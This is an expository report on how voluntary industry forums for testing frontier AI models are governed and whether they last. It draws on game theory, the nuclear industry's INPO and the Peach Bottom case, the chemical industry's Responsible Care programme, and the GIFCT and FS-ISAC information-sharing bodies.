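# Voluntary industry forums for testing frontier AI models: how they are governed and whether they last

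## What a voluntary testing forum does and why competitors join one

A voluntary testing forum is a standing body or agreement through which competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) coordinate safety work. Developers join by choice, and the forum has no legal power over them. Members may agree on how to test a model for danger, warn one another about flaws, or test a competitor's model.

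Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A body that admits members on this basis needs a more precise definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit dating from 2023, defines a frontier model in *Our mission* as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company that trails the leader by a few months therefore still qualifies.

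A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause severe harm, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it behaves as instructed. The same model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates capability evaluations, run before the developer adds safeguards, from safeguard evaluations, run afterwards. In a capability evaluation, testers look for the worst the model could do, so they may retrain it or give it extra tools. In a safeguard evaluation, they mostly use prompts to try to get past the finished model's safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. One group attempts steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen with the model's help, another group has only web search, and the difference in their results indicates how much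 danger the model adds. Behaviour tests cover what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it stays inside the limits its operator set.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models, but others can run them too. In cross-developer testing, one developer runs safety evaluations on a competitor's model. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. An embedded evaluator is a third party with standing access inside the developer, rather than access for a single test. In the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models and develops standards.

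A forum also has less power than a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them, usually under a government regulator. A forum can normally do no more than expel a member.

### Four functions

Forums do four separable jobs, one of which is setting common testing methods. Frontier AI testing is young, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. If two companies measure the same danger with different tests, nobody can compare the results. Agreeing on a method is also fairly easy, since a company can do it without revealing anything about its models.

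Members share information under an information-sharing agreement, a contract that sets what they may tell one another, in what form, and who may see it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or order requires it. Companies share information continuously and before incidents occur, and they can include near misses and odd signals that would not meet the criteria for a formal report.

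Testing one another's models goes further, because the tester examines the rival's model itself instead of relying on what the rival chose to write down. A competitor has the skill and the motive to find faults, which makes it a good tester but is also why a company might refuse to let it test.

The last job is brokering, which means passing information, requests or trust between parties that do not deal with each other directly. A forum might combine six companies' views of a threat into one answer for a government, or pass an official's question to engineers the official cannot otherwise reach. Brokering requires less of members than cross-testing does, but it only works if people outside the forum find it useful.

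### Why rivals cooperate, and why they hold back

Competitors' main reason to cooperate is that one company's accident can hurt all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses nuclear power as a comparison to argue that a single careless developer could devastate the industry. It argues that developers would keep the public's trust and their own profits by avoiding an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania.

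Duplicated tests are a smaller but more immediate problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that AI companies will not want to tailor access to each government safety institute, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. A testing method that everyone accepts would spare companies some of this repetition, whoever does the testing.

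The risk of a shared accident is a less reliable motive than it looks, though, because a firm that skimps on safety keeps the whole saving and bears only part of the damage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories racing for commercial leadership, in which each counts only its own share of the common hazard but keeps the full gain from moving sooner. Economists call this free riding, which means taking the benefits of a joint effort without bearing its costs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that free riding will leave care well below the efficient level.

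Rivals can still restrain themselves if they fear a common disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, independent rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the safety level, both firms face some chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A forum would seem to have most to offer in this middle range, where each firm mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. But the model is about development speed and contains no forum,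 so it is only suggestive about sharing test results.

Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to stay silent. In cybersecurity, firms exchange warnings through industry centres, but the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* says they hold back for fear of breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, or seeing sales or the share price fall once an attack becomes known. The Frontier Model Forum names similar fears for AI, and lists competition law among the requirements its own arrangements must meet. A useful warning may reveal a commercial secret if explaining how a safeguard failed means explaining how the company built it. Testing also takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that delays a release for extra tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

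### The sharing game

A small example shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that sharing a report costs the sharer 2, in staff time, exposure and lost advantage, and gives each other member 3. The numbers are arbitrary. With two members, A and B, one round looks like this:

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| A stays silent | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

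If B shares, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 by sharing and 3 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by staying silent. Either way, A gets 2 more by staying silent. The same holds for B, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both stay silent and get nothing, though each would have gained 1 if both had shared.

Suppose the members play repeatedly, and anyone who stays silent once is permanently excluded. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* calls a strategy that answers one deviation with permanent punishment a "grim trigger". Let d be the value of the next round relative to this one, so that at d = 0.9 a gain of 1 next round is worth 0.9 today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this number the "shadow of the future", and it can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

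- Sharing every round is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).
- Staying silent is worth 3 now and 0 ever after.
- Sharing pays when 1/(1 − d) ≥ 3, so 1 ≥ 3 − 3d, so d ≥ 2/3.

In a forum of six, each member gains 3 from each of the other five members' reports, or 15 a round. Subtracting 2 for the effort of producing its own report leaves a net gain of 13. A member that stops reporting gains 15 in one round and nothing after that.

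- Sharing pays when 13/(1 − d) ≥ 15, so 13 ≥ 15 − 15d, so d ≥ 2/15, or about 0.13.

A member still gets more in any single round by staying silent, 15 instead of 13. But it now gives up 13 in every later round to gain that extra 2, so even a firm that cares little about the future should share. With n members, sharing is the better choice for any firm that values a payoff in the next round at more than 2/(3(n − 1)) of the same payoff now.

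This threshold is suspiciously low, and it depends on several conditions holding. The example assumes that a member loses 2 by sharing a report, however many rivals read it. That is reasonable for the staff time spent on the report but doubtful for the secrets it reveals. If the sharer loses another 2 for every reader, each of six members gains 15 − 10 = 5 a round, and the threshold returns to 10/15 = 2/3.

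The other members also have to notice when a company is hiding flaws, since a company that reports none may have found none. Say they catch a silent member with probability q. Silence then saves 2 now and, with probability q, forfeits later rounds worth 13d/(1 − d). Sharing is at least as good as silence when 13qd/(1 − d) ≥ 2, or d ≥ 2/(2 + 13q). This threshold is 2/15 again if detection is certain, but it rises to about 0.61 if the chance of detection is one in ten, which is nearly as demanding as the two-member game. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find, in their own setting, that when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay makes it more tempting to break a pattern of restraint.

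Exclusion also has to cut a company off from what the others share. If an excluded company still picks up half of it, from publications or from staff it hires, the threshold doubles to 4/15. The remaining members may also want to readmit the company, because the five of them get 4 × 3 − 2 = 10 each without it and would get 13 each if it came back and shared. A member that expects to be readmitted has little to fear from exclusion. Excluding an AI developer also carries a risk for everyone, because the developer goes on building models without the others' warnings, and an accident with one of those models would hurt everyone.

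The shared accident does help in one way, by reducing the sharer's net loss from warning a rival. If the warning also makes the sharer safer by an amount worth 1, the net loss falls from 2 to 1 and the two-member threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If the safety benefit exceeds 2, sharing is worthwhile even in a single round.

A low threshold makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. If every other developer stays silent, silence is the best reply at any value of d, so a forum can get stuck with no one sharing. In theory, a known end date also prevents cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that players who know which round is last will defect in it, then see no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A developer that expects someone to win the AI race soon is in a similar position.

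Experiments with people broadly agree with the theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reports that in games where players contribute to a common pot, cooperation is common at first, but free riding takes over after several rounds. When players could pay to punish individual free riders, cooperation held. But punishing was expensive, and the benefits outweighed the cost only after many rounds.

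The nearest formal study of a real sharing body comes from computer security, where the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. Nineteen leading high-tech companies announced one in January 2001 (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005, *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*). *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and what portion of their knowledge to share. Both firms' total costs fall if somebody enforces sharing, but when each firm chooses for itself, the only equilibrium is no sharing, even though sharing has no direct cost in the model. This is because a well-informed partner cuts its own security spending, and so has less to offer in return.

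Gordon and colleagues also show that charging each member for the others' losses, less a fixed subsidy, would solve the problem in theory, provided the centre can verify those losses and knows each firm's risks. The limited evidence they had in 2003 suggested that members of the existing centres were sharing very little.

### Effectiveness and durability

Effectiveness and durability are useful measures for judging a forum. A forum is effective if its members act differently than they would have alone, and durable if it survives and keeps a useful function.

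A forum's effectiveness is hard to establish because nobody observes what its members would have done alone. Careful companies are probably more likely to join, so finding that members test more than outsiders proves little. It would be much better evidence if a company changed a safeguard because a rival warned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work over the long term is limited. Changes in behavior also do not always improve safety. In the model of Gordon and colleagues, firms that share information each spend less on security and, under some conditions, end up less secure.

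A forum counts as durable here only if it still does useful work. An organisation may take up a new purpose after its first one is met, fails or loses importance, which is called goal succession. A forum that does this is still durable if its new work is useful.

Effectiveness and longevity don't always go together in a forum. Two companies might test each other's models once, fix the problems they find and never repeat the exercise. A forum can also end because it succeeded, if a legislature writes its methods into law and a regulator takes over the work. Six members that share nothing with each other can go on meeting for years, because belonging looks responsible and leaving invites questions. Such a forum might still be useful to a government that wants to reach all six companies at once, even if each company tests its models just as it would have alone.

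## What nuclear power and chemicals showed about industry self-regulation, 1979 to 2022

Two American industries tried to regulate their own safety after a disaster, and both efforts have run long enough for researchers to judge them. Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. INPO has the better reputation and may well deserve it, but the evidence in its favour is thinner than the evidence against Responsible Care.

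### How INPO inspects its members

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island concluded that meeting the government's safety requirements was not enough. As GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recounted in 1991, the commission wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept its powers, and the job of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was to push plants beyond the legal minimum.

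The companies that INPO inspects also run it. Members elect the board every year, and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* lists a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member utilities. The board chooses INPO's president.

INPO keeps its evaluations private, but one set of them reached the regulator. Austin (1988), an executive at the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a file of INPO's correspondence about Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant the company ran in Pennsylvania. The file shows that INPO's inspectors and peer evaluators from the industry watch people at work and compare what they see with written objectives. One objective was that managers should monitor and improve what happens at the plant. In December 1985 the inspectors found that Peach Bottom's managers did too little day-to-day monitoring and coaching, and recommended that they watch operations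 more often.

INPO then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at a closed "exit meeting" and assigns the plant a performance category, the lowest of which is 5. A plant with a low rating gets a follow-up visit within months. INPO now also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes data on components, power output and events that let executives compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

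INPO's private rating of a plant puts pressure on companies because chief executives hear about it. They meet several times a year, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they must attend a meeting where INPO's plant evaluations are discussed. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's Cook nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

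A company's insurer may also receive its evaluations. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited required, as a condition of Philadelphia Electric's coverage, that INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors. Philadelphia Electric agreed in November 1984, a month before INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom.

### Three years of pressure on Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors saw clear signs of decline at the plant and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were unacceptably low, and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to discuss a control-rod error with him privately. The NRC was giving similar warnings, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had inspected the plant again, found some improvement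 and changed its rating from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers hired by the utility that ran the plant to make the control room more professional. The engineers had tried telling the utility's management first.

INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-member industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August, Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running reactors had not changed and that any improvement was unlikely to last. After its next inspection, INPO again rated the plant 5. When INPO's team met the chief executive in October, he asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

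In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, but agreed when Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Witnesses had described rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

Pate set all this out on 11 January 1988 in a letter to the chairman of the board's special committee. He blamed senior management, who he thought had scapegoated the operators. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the other utilities that owned a share of the plant, and the NRC's chairman. The company sent the letter to the NRC 18 days later. In his covering note, Austin claimed that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he also wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking for an outsider to lead the company's nuclear work.

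INPO's inspections found the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private pressure on the company did not fix it. The company responded with two improvement programmes and a reorganisation, and by its own account none of them changed attitudes at the plant. INPO's remaining option was to take its concerns beyond the chief executive, first to the board and then to the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator. It went to the last three only after the regulator had closed the plant.

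Sources disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credited chief executives and tough private reviews rather than federal authority or penalties. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the regulator a larger role. He called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", whose power to punish kept utilities honest with INPO. King and Lenox add that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown order. Peach Bottom supports Rees's view, because its chief executive had plenty of contact with his peers and still resisted them for years, even with a regulator in the background.

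People who wanted to copy INPO have usually wanted a government regulator as well. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. INPO and the NRC still work together, and in May 2026 they jointly produced the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

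The main case for INPO's success comes from Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He conducted well over a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had helped transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. His title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could ruin every other utility. But interviews cannot show how safe the plants would have been without INPO, and since every US nuclear station takes part, there are no non-members to compare. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's own lobby, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and that regulator's decision to concentrate on the largest risks.

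### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

Researchers can make that comparison in chemicals, because most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care. The industry adopted the programme while its reputation was falling sharply. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between companies. Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

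The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified practices rather than results. One required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress every year, the chief executive signed the form, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing.

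A programme like this invites adverse selection, meaning that the firms most eager to join are the ones with the most to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that membership cuts a company's expected losses from lawsuits and bad publicity by a tenth, and that the paperwork costs 5. A dirty company that expects losses of 100 saves 10 and joins, while a clean company that expects losses of 20 saves only 2 and stays out. The same result holds whenever outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones and joining does not force anyone to clean up.

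Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a firm joins in good faith or bad but then does less than it promised because nobody is checking. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identified collective action problems of this sort in Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main obstacles to any such scheme.

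King and Lenox tested what happened in practice by following 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme, and 160 did by 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group.

Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill legally requires emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted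 by plant size.

Members started out dirtier than other firms in the same line of business and were more often in dirtier lines, as adverse selection would predict. But they were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. Such firms have the most to lose from the industry's bad name, so some may have joined for respectable reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that the membership got worse over time, either through dirty firms joining in large numbers after 1990 or through clean ones leaving.

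Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between firms, they still estimated slower improvement among members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly the same pace. It is hard to find any benefit from membership in these figures.

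### Pollution rose and accidents may have fallen

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought this study had not dealt properly with firms choosing whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. So the pair looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, if Dow Chemical is under pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it is more likely to join, and its membership also covers its Louisiana plant. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to change its emissions, so any change there is probably due to the programme.

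An early draft of their study found no reduction in pollution and, in some versions, an increase of 7% to 9% relative to the number of employees. The version they published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back three to four years.

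A weakness of the method is its assumption that when a company learns to cut pollution at one plant, doing so at its other plants does not become much cheaper. The researchers ran statistical checks on this assumption, but supporters of Responsible Care think that spreading know-how is one of the programme's main functions.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about 3 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%.

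The programme probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the estimated 69%. Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate implies that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. It is also significant only at the 10% level, so if the programme did nothing, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. Matching members with non-members that looked similar gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

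Responsible Care was good at getting managers' attention, which may explain why it would help with accidents and not with pollution. Chief executives had to sign the safety reports, and at quarterly regional meetings those from leading firms pressed those from lagging firms to improve, much as they do at INPO. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents just by paying attention, and that the company then saves on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the register.

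Defenders of the programme say that emissions data leave out most of what it does. Its codes also covered emergency planning, worker safety, transport, and members' training of their suppliers and customers. Members met often to compare methods. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants in which this exchange worked best among companies that already had an environmental programme. If the know-how also reached non-members, members would look no better by comparison, even though both groups had gained.

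The speed-up among non-members after 1990 is consistent with this, but King and Lenox suggest an explanation less flattering to the programme, that campaigners had turned their attention to non-members. The emissions data cannot show which explanation is right. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's side replied that a United Nations summit had recognised the programme as a leading initiative, but that recognition is evidence of the programme's standing rather than its results. The industry's better argument was that it had replaced the old codes and was bringing in outside checks.

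### What outside certification changed

From 2005, independent auditors had to certify every member's management system, and all members had to complete the audits by the end of 2007. Many critics had asked for this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' plants before and after the change with plants outside the programme over the same years. Emissions fell in both groups, but certification did not make members' emissions fall any faster. The finished study, published in 2019, covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also found no discernible effect on average.

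Certification does not seem to have reduced accidents either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change in how often accidents happened or how bad they were. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement.

One likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, rather than that it had cut emissions. A company can have an excellent system of this kind and still emit as much as before. The programme also had less to add over time. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of its original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

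The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) is more positive. It reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But it gives no figures for non-members, and members' emissions were already falling before certification.

These results are specific to the United States. The programme runs in dozens of countries, and according to *Voluntary Codes*, a collection of case studies, chemical associations in many of them do not require their members to take part.

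King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation needs penalties, not just auditors, and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. An association's own staff are badly placed to do this because they work for the firms they would be punishing, and competition law often limits the penalties rivals can agree on. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance. INPO had both a regulator behind it and inspectors who knew how to run a reactor. Responsible Care eventually got impartial checks, but they were checks of paperwork, and firms still had little to fear from doing badly.

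The chemical association did have an advisory panel of members of the public. A former member writes in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006. He thinks self-regulation can do some good but cannot replace government regulation. An industry association can easily ignore or abolish an advisory panel, but INPO could not abolish the NRC.

### How far AI developers resemble either industry

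Only a few companies develop frontier AI models, so the field looks more like nuclear power than chemicals. Their chief executives could all meet together, and everyone would notice if one stopped coming. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had well over a hundred member firms in the United States, but more than a thousand others stayed outside it.

But government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, as King and Lenox note, so an engineer who inspected another company's control room learned little that his employer could use against it. An AI developer that inspected a competitor the way INPO inspects a plant would learn what its own engineers most want to know. A forum can reduce this problem by employing its own inspectors, as INPO does, though it would have to hire them from a small pool of people who have mostly worked for its members.

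AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. INPO spent three years on Peach Bottom, and at the end the reactors were the same, with many of the problems that inspectors had listed in 1984. An AI developer can replace its leading model several times in three years. A forum that works at INPO's pace would do better to examine company practices that change slowly, the kind that caused the trouble at Peach Bottom. These include how a company decides that a model is ready for release and what happens to employees who object.

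AI developers also have no close counterpart to the NRC. The Commerce Department's CAISI tests models but does not license them. A forum could instead try to get insurers, investors or large customers to put pressure on its members, since they might insist on seeing its findings before doing business with a member. This could help, but it would be a weak substitute for a licensing authority. Peach Bottom's insurer had arranged to see INPO's evaluations from 1984 onwards, and the plant still got worse.

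A forum is also more likely to do real safety work if its members fear an accident itself and not just the bad publicity. King and Lenox argue that the chemical industry organised to protect its reputation rather than the air and water, and that an association can protect a reputation by changing what people believe. Nuclear utilities cared about their reputation too, but a serious accident could also destroy a very expensive plant, which public relations could not restore. AI developers have some of both motives.

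Finally, it will be hard to tell whether an AI forum is working. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because federal law made thousands of factories report their emissions in the same way every year. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers do not yet agree on how to measure the dangers of their models. If all the leading developers join a forum at about the same time, researchers will also have no comparison group, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for other concentrated industries. They would then have to rely on records like the one Pate kept at Peach Bottom, which listed each dated warning with the company's response.

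## How earlier forums outlived their first purpose, 1999 to 2022

Organisations rarely close when their first job ends, because by then they have money, staff and members that could do something else. The standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt launched in January 1938 to fight polio (Waxman 2018). The foundation, later renamed the March of Dimes, says it spent the next 17 years funding the search for a vaccine while its volunteers helped patients. The Salk vaccine then prevented most polio in the United States. Cases fell 86%, from about 38,700 a year between 1950 and 1954 to 5,500 in 1957, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Basil O'Connor*.

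The sociologist David Sills studied the March of Dimes foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), as polio was declining. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the question they faced about where to direct their energy after polio. Sills wrote about a succession of goals, and the foundation soon went through one when it dropped infantile paralysis from its name and took up birth defects, among other conditions. A newspaper appeal of the time, *A Means to an End*, cited the vaccine to argue that an organisation that had beaten polio could surely prevent other crippling diseases. The foundation could change its goal fairly easily because its local chapters and fundraising drives worked for any disease.

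Industry forums seldom finish their first job so visibly. More often it becomes one task among several, and forums commonly start brokering between groups as well. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between two groups that do not talk to each other a structural hole, and argues that whoever bridges it hears news early and gains influence with both sides. But each side may suspect the broker of working for the other, and neither needs a broker once they start talking directly. INPO faced the problem of suspicion at Peach Bottom, where it needed the utility to be candid but eventually wanted the regulator to read its criticisms.

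### Terrorist content and the Christchurch attack

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Policy Commons' *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* lists the forum's aims as technical cooperation, research and help for smaller platforms. The forum's main tool is a shared database of hashes, numerical fingerprints of images, videos and other files. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, with a label for the type of content and the group behind it. Other members then check their own platforms for matches. According to GIFCT, members share no user data, and nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash.

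The database holds two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely with any change to the file, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash also finds copies that look similar. A simple version divides a picture into 16 squares and records a 1 for each square lighter than the picture's average and a 0 for each darker one. Adding a logo in one corner might change one digit, leaving the other 15 the same.

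Each company has to decide how many places must agree to count as a match. A threshold of 14 out of 16 catches the copy with the logo, and about 0.2% of random patterns of 1s and 0s would also match. A threshold of 10 catches more heavily edited copies, but about 23% of random patterns would match too. Real systems use much longer hashes, which makes accidental matches rarer, but they face the same trade-off.

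Even a perfect match does not show how the material is being used. A news report that reuses an attacker's footage can match, just as copies posted by his supporters do. GIFCT therefore lets each member decide what to remove, and members can record disagreement with a label.

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. On 15 March 2019 a gunman who belonged to none of these groups killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. GIFCT widened its rules that year to include footage that attackers make of their own violence. It also adopted a crisis protocol for alerting members when such footage is spreading, so that they can share hashes quickly.

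The attack also changed how the companies ran GIFCT. By 2020 they had turned it from a consortium into a separate organisation with its own staff. The handover was slow, and GIFCT did not report until 2022 that its staff had fully taken over management of the database (GIFCT, 2022). The new organisation has an advisory committee of government officials, academics and civil-society groups. Like the chemical industry's public panel, the committee can only advise, and the member companies' board makes the decisions.

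Critics then disagreed about how much the database should cover. GIFCT had hired the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights, and it used the results in a plan to widen the database (GIFCT, 2021). BSR's main finding was that many of the people GIFCT consulted thought the database reflected a bias in counterterrorism towards paying too much attention to Islamist content and too little to white supremacist content. GIFCT responded by adding attackers' manifestos and links to terrorist material.

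Other critics worried about widening the database. Emma Llansó warned in a 2020 Techdirt article that sharing knowledge about moderation should not become a "backdoor to cross-platform censorship". If one company labels a video wrongly, the mistake can spread to every member that trusts the label, and small platforms with few moderators are probably the most likely to trust it. Widening the database to address the complaint about bias therefore increases this danger, unless outsiders can check what the companies have added. GIFCT later had START, an academic terrorism research centre, recommend ways to improve the database's transparency and accuracy. GIFCT planned to carry out the recommendations during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

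GIFCT probably survived because of both the Christchurch attack and its database. The attack made governments care about the forum and gave it a second purpose, and the database gave moderators a reason to use it day to day. But its funding has been less dependable: revenue fell from $3.8 million in 2022 to $3.2 million in 2024, according to tax data in Grantable's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, and GIFCT spent more than it received in all three years.

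### How banks came to pay for their own contact point

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) began with more secrecy and a narrower job. In May 1998 a US presidential directive asked private industry to help protect the country's critical systems, and proposed centres where companies could pool warnings. Wentworth (2000), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, describes the finance centre, which opened on 1 October 1999. It handled only cyber threats, let members submit reports anonymously, admitted no government members, and would not disclose who its members were.

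Route Fifty's *Treasury kicks off new financial infrastructure protection effort* (2003) reports that President Clinton ordered the centre's creation to prepare for the Year 2000 rollover, when many people feared that computers would misread the date. If so, its original purpose expired three months after it opened. Wentworth's account, written much closer to the events, gives the broader aim of protecting the industry's systems, which had no end date.

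Keeping government out let banks share weaknesses with one another through their private centre without exposing them to public requests for government documents. The telecommunications industry gave the job to a joint industry-government body, which dated from 1984 and took this on as a new purpose. Because the public can request documents that the government holds, a telephone company that reported a weakness to that body risked having it released.

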